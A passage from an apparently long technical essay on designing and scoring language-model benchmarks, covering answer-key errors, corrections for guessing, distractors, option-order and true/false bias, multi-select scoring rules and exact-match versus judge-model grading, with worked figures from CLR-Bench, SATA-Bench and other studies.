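| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90% | 36.4% | 7.87% | 47.45% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.94% | 29.0% | 8.25% | 43.07% |

An item counts as edited if the auditors changed its question or key, and all the scores are for text-only items. Gemini gained 29.9 points on the edited items and 7.8 points overall. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the edited ones make up 26% of the total (7.8 / 29.9). The same calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models with published scores, and 24% and 29% for the other two. So the auditors probably edited about a quarter of the text-only items, though some edits only fixed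 formatting.

After revision, every model did better on the edited items than on the test as a whole. Many of the edited items may have been fairly ordinary questions that had seemed hard only because of a mistake. Other explanations are possible, since some of the corrections came from models, which may have tilted the new keys towards their answers, and the full test still includes the uncertain items.

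Without the errors, all seven models scored between 7.8 and 11.5 points higher overall, and none overtook another. Like contamination, errors in a benchmark can badly distort models' scores but leave the models in roughly the right order. This becomes less likely as models approach the highest score that the faulty answer keys allow, because the remaining differences depend partly on which model happens to match more of the wrong keys.

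Scale Labs calls this limit the "noise ceiling". If a quarter of the items are faulty and a perfect model would match only about 14% of their keys, the average for these seven models, the ceiling for the original test is about 78%. The top score on the leaderboard is 54.8%. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the benchmark, released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition meant for researchers to switch to once models reach the ceiling. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which will need especially careful checking.

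Statistics about scores can't reveal these faults. In their index of benchmark quality, Zhu and colleagues ranked Humanity's Last Exam first out of 158 benchmarks, based on how well it separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves and how many capable models have reported scores on it. They didn't check any answer keys, and wrong keys raise a benchmark's rating for room for improvement because they lower the scores of models that answer correctly.

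An audit that finds no errors is reassuring only if it is large enough. *VeRA* (2026) describes software that writes new versions of competition mathematics problems, along with programs that calculate the answers. Experts checked 220 of these items and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, or 2.0% if versions of the same problem tend to share mistakes. When the software tried to make problems harder, only 1,733 of 2,299 candidates (75%) passed the first audit, and another 454 passed after repairs.

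As a rule of thumb, if an audit of *n* random items finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. For CLR-Bench, a clean audit of 100 items would still allow an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 wrong answer keys among its 1,018 items. A clean audit of 300 items would lower the limit to 1%. At half an hour per item, the 300-item audit would take 150 hours, or between nine and ten hours for one specialist in each of the 16 subjects.

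## Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions

Even when a question's answer key is correct, a model can choose the right answer by luck. Closed questions differ in how often this happens and in how much the options help the model.

A test-taker can answer a multiple-choice question by recognising the right option or by ruling out the others. A true-or-false question offers no alternatives to compare the statement with, so the test-taker must also decide how accurate the statement has to be to count as true.

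In CLR-Bench's multiple-choice item on monotonicity, the keyed option is loosely worded because it describes inference rules as staying valid, whereas monotonicity is about conclusions. It is still clearly the best of the four options, but an expert who saw it alone as a true-or-false statement might reasonably reject it.

The same item also gives a test-taker a better than 25% chance of guessing correctly. Two of its four options make the same wrong claim. Since only one option can be right, a test-taker who notices this can reject both without knowing what monotonicity means, which leaves two options and a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

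### Correcting for guessing

The chance level is 25% with four options and 50% for true-or-false, so raw scores on the two types aren't comparable. The usual correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

If a model knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is *K* + (1 − *K*) × chance. Solving for *K* gives the formula. Random guessing comes out at 0 and a perfect score at 1.

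Here are GPT-4 Turbo's results from Dong and colleagues' leaderboard, assuming that all the multiple-choice items have four options like the printed example:

| Question type | Right answers | Score | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 179 of 217 | 82.49% | 25% | 76.7% |
| True-or-false | 202 of 316 | 63.92% | 50% | 27.8% |

The gap between the two types grows from 19 percentage points to 49. Teachers sometimes apply the same correction by subtracting points for wrong answers. On true-or-false items they subtract one point for each wrong answer, so GPT-4 Turbo's 202 right and 114 wrong answers earn 88 points out of 316, which is again 27.8%.

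GPT-4 Turbo may have known more or less than 27.8% of the material. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and the formula will count some of that luck as knowledge. Confident mistakes lower the corrected score, because a model that has learned something false does worse than it would by guessing. Wrong answer keys lower it too. If 5% of the true-or-false keys were wrong, a model that knew everything would score 95%, which the formula would turn into 90%.

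The correction also widens the margin of error, from about 5 points to about 11 for GPT-4 Turbo on true-or-false questions. It never changes the order of models on a single question type, since it adjusts all their scores in the same way, but it matters when comparing question types or averaging them.

Another assumption is that a model with no knowledge would score 50% on true-or-false questions. Random guessing does average 50%, whatever the answer key. But if 60% of the statements are false, a model that always answers "false" scores 60% without reading them. GPT-4 Turbo's 63.92% would then be only 9.8% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. Anyone with CLR-Bench's data file can find the right baseline by counting the true and false answers, and a benchmark builder should publish that count.

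### Scores far below chance

Two models on the leaderboard, gemma2-9b and qwen1.5-7b-chat, each scored 11.71% on true-or-false questions, or 37 right out of 316. Guessing would get about 158 right, and almost never fewer than 130. The two models must have failed to give a readable "true" or "false" on some questions, because otherwise reversing their answers would have scored 88.29%, far above the best of the 40 models.

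A strong preference for one answer probably doesn't explain the 11.71% score either. A model that always answered "true" would get that score only if about 88% of the statements were false, and in that case always answering "false" would have outscored every model on the leaderboard.

The likely cause is that the marking program couldn't read most of the answers. Dong and colleagues asked the models for a rationale and an answer in a fixed format and marked true-or-false questions by exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong place could be marked wrong. Closely related models scored much higher, with 55.70% for gemma2-9b-it and 47.15% for qwen1.5-7b.

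The rationale scores support this explanation for qwen1.5-7b-chat. Its combined score for answer and rationale was 27.22%, higher than its score for answers alone. This is possible because a good rationale earns up to half a point even when the answer is wrong. For the totals to add up, at least 98 of its 279 "wrong" answers must have come with a rationale that earned some credit. Some of those rationales may really have contradicted the model's answer, but it seems more likely that the model explained the statement correctly and then failed to give a readable verdict.

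The correction for guessing would turn a score of 11.71% into −76.6%, which is meaningless as a measure of knowledge. Builders should report the share of unreadable answers separately and check the raw output whenever a model scores well below chance.

### How many options to write

Adding options lowers the score expected from guessing, but only if the extra distractors are plausible. *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items*, Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research in education, concluded that three options are enough in most settings. Question writers often can't think of a third distractor that many students would choose, and shorter items leave time for more questions.

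Models don't run out of time the way human test-takers do, but the time for writing distractors is still limited. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing, and a builder has time to write 600 distractors, enough for 200 four-option items or 300 three-option ones. The margin of error on the corrected score would be about 8.5 points with four options and 7.5 with three. If stems take longer to write and the builder only has time for 200 of them, four options are better than three (8.5 points against 9.2), as long as the third distractor is any good.

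MMLU-Pro used a model to expand MMLU's questions from four options to as many as ten. *BenchMarker* checked both benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice questions. The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The correct answer is "zero", but the model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

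These percentages are rough because they come from judge models, which agreed only moderately with people. But both faults are serious, because an implausible distractor raises the score a model can get by guessing, and a correct one makes the test look harder than it is. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, and some of that drop probably comes from correct distractors rather than harder reasoning.

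The best source of distractors is the mistakes people make. For arithmetic problems, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted*, used numbers 5% and 20% away from the right answer, and numbers produced by applying random operations to the figures in the problem. Those produced by random operations come closest to a student's error, such as adding instead of multiplying. A builder with old exam scripts could use the most common wrong answers.

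### Answering without the stem

Distractors can also reveal the key. If the key is the longest option, the only one that fits the grammar of the stem, or the only one of its kind, a test-taker may find it without knowing the subject. An easy test for this is to ask a model to choose from the options without seeing the stem.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran this test on 12 models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

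Much of this success came from working out what the missing question was. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' explanations on ARC. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Working out the question takes some knowledge of science, so a high options-only score doesn't prove that a benchmark is broken, but it does mean that 25% is too low a baseline for what a model can score without reading the question.

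Other correct answers came from clues in the options. One question asks which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers removed this clue by replacing the engine with a gas stove, which kept the chemistry being tested the same. The model then picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

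*BenchMarker* uses this distinction to find faulty items. It flags an item only if models choose the right option without the stem and also fail to guess the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspicious items from 83% to 6%. A builder can run the same check and have an expert rewrite only the flagged items.

Poor writing in general seems to matter more than shortcuts. *BenchMarker*'s ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more of the 19 rules and 83% on the rest. Dropping the badly written items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Those models had been within two points of each other, so small changes in their scores were enough to reorder them.

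### "None of the above"

Builders sometimes add "None of the above" so that test-takers can't simply pick the most plausible option. Its effect depends almost entirely on whether "None of the above" is the correct answer.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on two altered versions of MMLU questions. Scores barely changed when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option. When it replaced the correct option, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found the same pattern in six open models on science and mathematics questions, with a median fall of 34.6 points when "None of the above" was the correct answer and 1.2 points when it was a wrong option. Students have trouble with it too, and in one study that Tam and colleagues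 cite, their average score dropped from 61% to 42% when it was the correct answer.

When "None of the above" replaces the correct answer, the test-taker has to rule out every other option, as in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' experiment with "None of the other answers". This is hard when one of the options is nearly right. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about the stage at which an unborn animal has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but if that option is replaced, a test-taker may reasonably choose "an embryo", the previous stage, as the nearest answer. Scores fell less in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't among the options.

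So the option is reasonable for calculations and risky for definitions. It also has to be the key about as often as any other option, or test-takers can learn to ignore it or to pick it automatically. MMLU has this problem with options that refer to other options, such as "All of the above". In a sample of 1,140 questions, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) found 78 with an option of this kind, and it was the key in 41 of them. A test-taker who always chose it would get roughly half of those questions right. Partial knowledge can also be enough to pick "All of the above", since anyone who is sure that two options are correct doesn't need to evaluate the third.

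### The order of the options

Reordering the options can change a model's answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested models on all of MMLU four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, C and D in turn. The table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
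|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The effect is mostly a problem for small models that answer without reasoning, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost none of it. Large models can still show it, however. GPT-5.2 had a spread of 20.8 points on Chinese questions even when prompted to think step by step, though that test used a smaller sample.

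The 56.9-point spread for Qwen3-1.7B appeared only when the prompt included five solved examples, so the examples may have biased the model towards certain letters. CLR-Bench could have a similar problem because it gives models one fixed example for each question type and subject. If the true-or-false example for databases has the answer "false", a weak model may lean towards "false" on every database item. Varying the example's answer would prevent this.

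Balancing the correct answers across A, B, C and D stops a model from gaining on average by favouring one letter, but its answers to individual questions can still change with the order of the options. Hanna and Feng rotated the options through all four positions and counted the questions on which a model didn't always choose the same option. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate wherever the correct answer was placed, yet its choice changed on 22.54% of MMLU questions, compared with 20.26% for GPT-4.1 mini and 54.74% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Telling GPT-4.1 mini to reason first lowered its figure by about 7 percentage points and raised its accuracy by about the same amount.

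For an overall score, one balanced random order is usually enough. If a builder wants to use models' answers to decide which items to keep, it is worth running all four rotations and taking the most common answer. The builder should first remove "All of the above" options, which make no sense at the top of a list. These options can also make a model that handles them badly appear biased against position D, since 37 of the 41 that were correct in Hanna and Feng's sample were at D.

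### Balancing true and false

True-or-false questions have their own version of position bias, as students tend to prefer "true". *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) found that 1,575 students in classroom polls chose "true" 59.5% of the time on average. They were right on 76.9% of the true statements and 64.0% of the false ones.

Models don't share a single preference. Song and colleagues took 300 grade-school mathematics problems and 300 short stories that ask where something is, then asked models whether a proposed answer was right. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the differences are striking:

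| Model | Mathematics, answer true | Mathematics, answer false | Stories, answer true | Stories, answer false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.00% | 97.33% | 67.67% | 97.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.67% | 96.67% | 16.33% | 92.67% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.33% | 10.00% | 99.33% | 19.00% |

Gemma answered "true" to nearly everything, so its score on a real benchmark would depend mainly on how many statements were true. GPT-3.5 had a strong bias in the opposite direction on the stories. *SocietyBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark of event forecasting, also found a bias towards denial. Six models averaged 76.1 on events that didn't happen and 60.3 on events that did. *SocietyBench* keeps the two kinds of question close to equal in number so that models can't gain points through habitual scepticism.

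With equal numbers of true and false statements, a model can't raise its average accuracy by always favoring one answer, but reporting its accuracy on each kind separately reveals much more. The mean of the two accuracies, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) instead uses the lower of the two, so such a model scores 0. On the mathematics problems, Gemma would score 54% using the mean and 10% using the lower accuracy. The lower accuracy is a better warning of bias toward one answer, though it heavily penalizes a knowledgeable model with only a mild bias.

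### What makes a statement testable

False statements can be too easy to reject even when true and false statements are equally common. GPT-4o correctly rejected 97% of the false answers in the stories, but its reasoning was correct for only 68% of them. A model that works out the wrong location will still reject the proposed one unless the two coincide. Song and colleagues picked the false answers at random, so these were rarely the answers a model would reach by faulty reasoning. A good false statement, like a good distractor, contains a mistake that people make.

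A true-or-false statement has to be clearly true or clearly false. "Hash tables are often fast" is hard to call false because "often" is vague. "Binary search on a sorted list of 1,000 items examines at most 10 of them" is definitely true, and someone who doesn't understand binary search is unlikely to know it. Absolute words often signal that a statement is false, as "unlimited" does in CLR-Bench's item on memory hierarchy. Writers can weaken this clue by also using words like "always" and "never" in true statements, where the subject allows it.

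Each statement should also make only one claim. "TCP delivers data in order and encrypts it" is false because TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, doesn't encrypt anything. But a model that gets both facts backwards, and would say that TCP encrypts data and delivers it out of order, would also answer "false" and get the point. Testing each claim in a separate item would reveal both errors.

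The most reliable format is a pair of statements that differ in one detail, such as "at most 10" and "at most 5" in the binary search example. *FormInv* (2026), a method for testing whether models handle reworded mathematics consistently, includes false theorems of this sort. One is that *x*² is greater than 0 for every real number *x*, which fails only when *x* is 0. Each false theorem comes with a checked counterexample, which confirms that "false" is the correct answer.

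If a model must get both statements in a pair right to earn the point, always answering "true" scores 0 and independent coin flips score 25%, the same as guessing on a four-option question. The two statements must appear in separate conversations, since either one would help the model answer the other. Pairing uses two statements to test one fact, so CLR-Bench's 316 true-or-false items would make only 158 pairs, but that is still more than enough.

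## Multi-select questions

In a multiple-choice question, only one option is correct, so a test-taker can compare the options and pick the best one. A multi-select question can have several correct options, so the test-taker has to decide whether each one is correct, even after finding one that is.

A multi-select question resembles a series of true-or-false questions but isn't equivalent to one. Four true-or-false questions have 16 possible patterns of answers. GraphRAG-Bench's multi-select questions have two to four correct options out of four, which rules out the pattern with no correct option and the four with only one, leaving 11. The test-taker can also compare the options, which appear together.

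Models can score very differently on "select all that apply" questions when each option is asked as a separate yes-or-no question. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave seven small open models the same questions in both formats. With separate yes-or-no questions, Phi-3 7B's share of fully correct answers rose from 3% to 25%. A small DeepSeek-R1 model's share fell from 9% to 0.1% because it answered "yes" far too often.

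### Disclosing the number of correct options

A builder must also decide how much to tell the test-taker about the number of correct options. He, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *CMMU*, a benchmark of Chinese school questions with one to four correct options out of four, and told models only that more than one option might be correct. Xu and colleagues told models that every question had at least two correct options.

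In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues told three models exactly how many options were correct for each question. The average share of fully correct answers rose from 33% to 54%. Telling the models only the average number of correct options across the whole benchmark lowered the share to 27%.

Luck probably explains little of the 21-point gain, since many of these questions have 15 options. If five of the 15 are correct, there are 3,003 possible sets of five. More likely, the models could often identify the strongest options but not how many were correct. A model given the number of correct options only has to rank the options and select that many from the top. Without the number, it has to judge whether each option is correct, which is a better test of whether it can find the complete answer.

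With only four options, disclosure also helps a guesser a lot. The table shows the scores from guessing in GraphRAG-Bench's format. The last two columns use the benchmark's scoring rule, which gives 1 point for the full set of correct options, 0.5 for an incomplete set with no wrong options, and 0 for anything else.

| Correct options | Possible keys | Chance of guessing the full set if the number is disclosed | Average points for one random option | Average points for a random set of two to four |
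|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.55 |

If the number of correct options isn't disclosed, a guesser who picks a random set of two to four options has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of getting the question fully right. Flipping a coin for each option lowers the chance to 1 in 16 (about 6%), because some of the resulting sets can't be correct.

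Under the half-credit rule, however, a guesser does best by choosing only one option. If all 11 keys were equally common, a single option would earn 32% on average, compared with 18% for a random set. The correction for guessing therefore needs a different baseline for each scoring rule, and 9% is correct only if incomplete answers earn nothing. A builder who keeps half credit could reject answers with fewer than two options, since they can't be complete. The best blind guess would then be a random pair, which earns 23%.

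### Scoring rules

CLR-Bench very probably uses the half-credit rule too. Its text describes exact matching for multi-select questions, but one of its tables lists half a point for a partial answer, and the published scores fit the table. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 71.62% is 79.5 points out of 111.

Dong and colleagues call this a "dilemma" for the model, which can choose more options and risk scoring zero, or choose only the one it is surest of and take half the marks. If two options are correct and the model is certain of one, choosing only that one scores 0.5. Adding a second option that is right with probability *p* scores *p* on average, so it raises the expected score only if *p* is above 50%.

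With three correct options, the rule can discourage a fairly knowledgeable model from answering in full. Suppose the model is certain of one option and 70% sure of each of the other two, independently. Adding both earns the full point only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the model should give just the one it is certain of. Adding only one of the two is worse still, because the answer would be incomplete and might be wrong. This incentive matters only if the model knows the scoring rule, though a model that doesn't know it may still gain or lose points by habitually answering cautiously.

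With half credit, the score also doesn't show how many answers were fully right. GPT-4 Turbo earned 87 points on CLR-Bench's 111 multi-select questions. It could have got 87 fully right and 24 wrong, or 63 fully right and 48 half right, so its share of fully right answers could be between 57% and 78%. This makes multi-select scores hard to compare with multiple-choice scores. Dong and colleagues report a sharp decline on multi-select questions, but seven of the 40 models they tested had higher answer scores on them than on multiple-choice questions, including Claude 3 Opus (81.53% against 80.18%).

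*MULTI* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, uses a proportional rule from China's university entrance exam. Each correct option earns a point, but any wrong option reduces the score for the question to zero. Choosing two of three correct options therefore scores higher than choosing only one. Each extra guess is also riskier, because the test-taker has more points to lose. If the options already chosen are certain to be right, adding a second raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, a third if it is more than 67% likely, and a fourth if it is more than 75% likely.

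Guessing one of four options at random earns 25% of the points on average under this rule, however many options are correct. VisCPM, a weak model, scored 27.7% but got no question fully right. It may have chosen one option each time. Zhu and colleagues reported both this score and the percentage of questions answered fully correctly.

Another approach is to mark each option separately, giving credit for choosing a correct option or leaving out a wrong one. This uses the most information but gives too much credit to a test-taker who selects everything. If GraphRAG-Bench's 11 possible answer keys were equally common, selecting all four options would earn 64%.

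Some rules instead penalise wrong choices without reducing the score to zero. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about microscope images, adapts the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of chosen options that are correct) with recall (the share of correct options that are chosen). It counts each wrong choice six times when calculating precision, then multiplies the score of any imperfect answer by 0.6.

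Here is how the rules would mark some answers to CLR-Bench's malware question, whose key is A, B and C:

| Answer | All-or-nothing | Half credit | Proportional | Each option marked | SPM-Bench penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| A, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

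SPM-Bench's penalty is meant to score any answer that includes a wrong option below an answer that selects only one correct option. That works in the paper's example, which has two correct options, but here selecting every option scores the same as selecting only A.

All-or-nothing scoring is probably the best main score for a textbook benchmark. It is easy to understand, gives a low score for guessing and doesn't reward a model for selecting only the options it is sure of. But it scores a near miss the same as a completely wrong answer, so the builder should also report precision and recall.

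### The malware question

In a CLR-Bench multi-select question on analysing malware behaviour, the answer key lists three techniques as correct: static analysis (examining a program without running it), dynamic analysis (running it and watching what happens) and behavioural analysis. The only option not listed as correct is network analysis.

That verdict is hard to defend. The basic dynamic analysis taught in *Practical Malware Analysis*, a standard 2012 textbook by Michael Sikorski and Andrew Honig, includes capturing a malicious program's network traffic and setting up a fake network for it to contact. Much malware steals data or receives commands from a remote server, so its traffic is an important part of its behaviour.

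The question asks only which techniques are used, and network analysis is used, even if the term usually means studying a network and not a particular program. Static analysis is arguably a weaker fit, because it examines the program's code instead of watching its behaviour. "Behavioural analysis" is also often another name for dynamic analysis, or for part of it. So an expert could reasonably choose all four options, or all but static analysis.

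The gold rationale doesn't settle the matter because it only describes the strengths of the three accepted techniques. Dong and colleagues require rationales for multi-select questions to explain why the rejected options are wrong. Under the half-credit rule, a model that uses information about traffic analysis and selects all four options scores zero, while a model that selects only static analysis gets half a point.

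In a multi-select question, one doubtful option makes the whole key doubtful, whereas a single-answer question still works if one option is partly right, as long as another is clearly better. If experts disputed 3% of the verdicts on individual options, and the disputes were independent, about 11% of four-option questions would have at least one disputed verdict (1 − 0.97⁴). Expert reviewers should therefore judge each option separately, without seeing the key.

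An easy way to repair the malware question is to ask which techniques require running the malware. The options could be recording the files it changes, capturing the traffic it sends, listing the readable text in its file, and comparing its file with a database of known malware. The first two are correct, and the other two are clearly wrong.

### SATA-Bench

SATA-Bench, the benchmark behind the experiments on yes-or-no questions and disclosure, has 1,604 questions with at least two correct options each. Xu and colleagues built it from six existing datasets on reading comprehension, toxic language, news, biomedicine, European law and biotechnology events. Most were collections of documents already labeled by topic. The researchers turned the correct labels into correct options and, in most cases, drew the wrong options at random from the unused labels. They then removed questions that were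 vague, unusually easy or hard to read, or too similar to others, and had people check the rest.

The table gives some of the results. The last column is the average number of options chosen minus the number that were correct.

| Test-taker | Fully right | Precision | Recall | Options chosen minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 |
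| Claude 3.7 | 37.8% | 85.4% | 77.2% | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 |
| Non-expert people | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 |

Most models chose too few options. Xu and colleagues call this count bias and suggest that it comes from training and testing on questions with a single answer. Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case, with higher precision than o3 but less than half as many fully correct answers. By contrast, GPT-4.1 chose almost exactly the right number of options on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose slightly too many. Claude 3 Sonnet chose the right number most often, but only 48% of the time.

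The models also showed selection bias, a tendency to favour or avoid particular letters. When the researchers shuffled the options, Claude 3 Haiku's share of fully correct answers fell by 24 points. An error in the test may explain part of this drop, since Haiku's precision fell by 35 points while Llama 3.1 405B's fell by only 4.

These models could have reasoned well and still scored low. A model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get 66% of four-option questions fully right but only 21% of 15-option questions. Many questions also depend on how librarians or officials label documents, so a model may be marked wrong for omitting a label that a reasonable reader would also omit. This may be why the models left out the most options in biomedicine, where they chose 1.7 too few on average, and hardly any in news.

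The answer keys may also be biased towards the answers of four models that the researchers later tested, including Claude 3.7, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5. The people who checked the keys saw these models' anonymous answers alongside the original answer.

### Newer models

SATA-Bench's published scores cover models only up to spring 2025. SPM-Bench includes models from 2026, though its questions are about images and a Gemini model wrote them. Its published scores under all-or-nothing scoring range from 43% to 83%, so newer models can often select the full set of correct answers.

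The scoring rule also changes the ranking. Kimi K2.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 79.0% to 73.4% under all-or-nothing scoring, but lost by 84.0% to 87.6% under the proportional rule. Sonnet evidently gave more answers that were incomplete but included no wrong options.

These figures need checking, however. Claude Opus 4.7 has a published score of 93.6% under the penalty rule, but only 79.3% of its answers were fully right. Each of its other answers can earn at most 0.6 points, so its score can't be higher than 91.7%. GPT-5.5 got only 54.6% of the questions fully right, while the older GPT-5.1 got 69.6%, which may also point to a problem with the test. If the researchers published the options each model chose, anyone could recalculate the scores under any of these rules.

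## Fill-in-blank and open-ended questions

Constructed-response questions have no options, so guessing almost never works, but marking them takes much more than reading the test-taker's choice.

A fill-in-blank question asks for a missing word, number or short phrase, and an open-ended question asks for free text, which can be one word or several paragraphs.

### An unclear border

These definitions overlap. One of CLR-Bench's open-ended questions is how many nodes are at level 4 of a complete binary tree with 20 nodes, where the root is at level 0. Each node in a binary tree has at most two nodes directly below it, and every level of a complete binary tree is full except possibly the last. Levels 0 to 3 hold 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 nodes, which leaves 5 for level 4. Because the answer is a single number, the question could be rewritten as "A complete binary tree with 20 nodes has ___ nodes at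 level 4." The item on Knuth's algorithm also has a number as its answer, but CLR-Bench classifies it as fill-in-blank.

The label matters because CLR-Bench marks the two types differently. A wrong number in a blank scores zero, while a wrong number in an open-ended item could earn half a mark for being "partially correct". It would be better to sort items by how much their right answers can vary. The tree question has one right answer. The question about why a router's input ports keep copies of the forwarding table has one right explanation, but people could word it in many ways. A request for an example of a graph with a cycle has infinitely many right answers.

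The expected answer to CLR-Bench's fill-in-the-blank question on tf-idf is "term frequency", but the sentence around the blank already contains "frequently", "term" and the abbreviation "tf", so someone who has never studied search engines could probably fill it in. A strict marking program would also reject "tf", even though it is correct.

A better blank would require an answer that the sentence doesn't contain. For example, the item could define idf as log(*N*/*n*), where *n* of the *N* documents contain the term, and leave blank the tf-idf weight of a term that appears in every document. The answer is 0, because log(1) is 0.

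### Exact match

Exact match marks an answer correct only if it is the same as the key, usually after a program has removed differences in capitals and punctuation. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It rarely marks a wrong answer correct unless the key is wrong, but it can mark many right answers wrong.

String matching loses little accuracy when answers have only a few possible forms. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared it with a judge model, GPT-5 mini, on 128,613 answers to closed questions about medical images. The two methods agreed on 97.9% of the answers. A person checked 150 of the disagreements and found that the judge was right in 91.3% of them.

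When answers are more varied, a rule-based checker can reject a very large share of the correct ones. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that such a checker accepted only 22.2% of about 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted. It did worst on lists and text. Gemini had probably accepted some wrong answers, and the checker was built for mathematics, but neither is likely to explain most of the gap.

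Rule-based checkers also make mistakes in mathematics. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one of three checkers rejected "f(x) = 2x" although the answer key had the same formula, and two of the three rejected a correct list of ten numbers that the model had split into two groups of five. A builder can prevent some of these errors by listing several accepted answers, such as "term frequency" and "tf", and by stating the required form in the question.

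Scores on what are very probably the same questions suggest how much the marking method matters. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored far higher on blanks in GraphRAG-Bench than GPT-4o did in CLR-Bench:

| Question type | GPT-4o in CLR-Bench | GPT-4o mini in GraphRAG-Bench | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 84.33% | 81.11% | Same |
| Multi-select | 76.58% | 76.68% | Very probably the same |
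| True-or-false | 63.92% | 75.95% | Same |
| Fill-in-blank | 54.29% | 74.29% | Exact match in CLR-Bench, judge model in GraphRAG-Bench |
| Open-ended | 34.01% | 52.23% | Similarity, then judge model with experts in CLR-Bench; judge model in GraphRAG-Bench |

GPT-4o had the best fill-in-blank score of the 40 models in CLR-Bench, with 57 of 105 answers right. In Xiao and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4o mini earned 78 points out of 105. They didn't require an exact match, because a correct answer can be worded differently from the answer key. Their judge model could also give half marks for blanks. For example, another system scored 70.95%, which is 74.5 points out of 105. GPT-4o mini may therefore have got as few as 51 blanks fully right and the other 54 half right.

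The marking method probably explains much of the 20-point gap on fill-in-the-blank questions, but the prompts differed too. The 12-point gap on true-or-false questions shows that something other than the marking method can change scores a lot. Measuring the marking method's share would require marking one set of answers both ways.

### Numerical tolerance

A program that grades numerical answers has to accept values close to the key, because people round intermediate results differently. SciBench, by Wang and colleagues, allows a relative error of 5%, so an answer *a* counts as correct if |*a* − *k*| ≤ 0.05 × |*k*|, where *k* is the key. For example, it stores √2/π as 0.450, so any answer from 0.4275 to 0.4725 passes.

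A tolerance of 5% is too generous for counts. If the key is 40, it accepts every whole number from 38 to 42, and an answer off by one passes whenever the key is 20 or more. It can also hide a mistake in method. Someone who calculates the sample variance of 25 measurements by dividing by 25 instead of 24 gets a result only 4% too low. But if the key is 0, a relative tolerance allows no error.

Very large and very small numbers need separate treatment. Wang and colleagues store 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m as the number 2.2 with the unit "10⁻³¹ m". The model then needs the unit to answer in the right form, but including it in the question reveals the answer's order of magnitude. A safer design requires exact answers for counts and sets a tolerance for each of the other items.

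### Similarity to a reference answer

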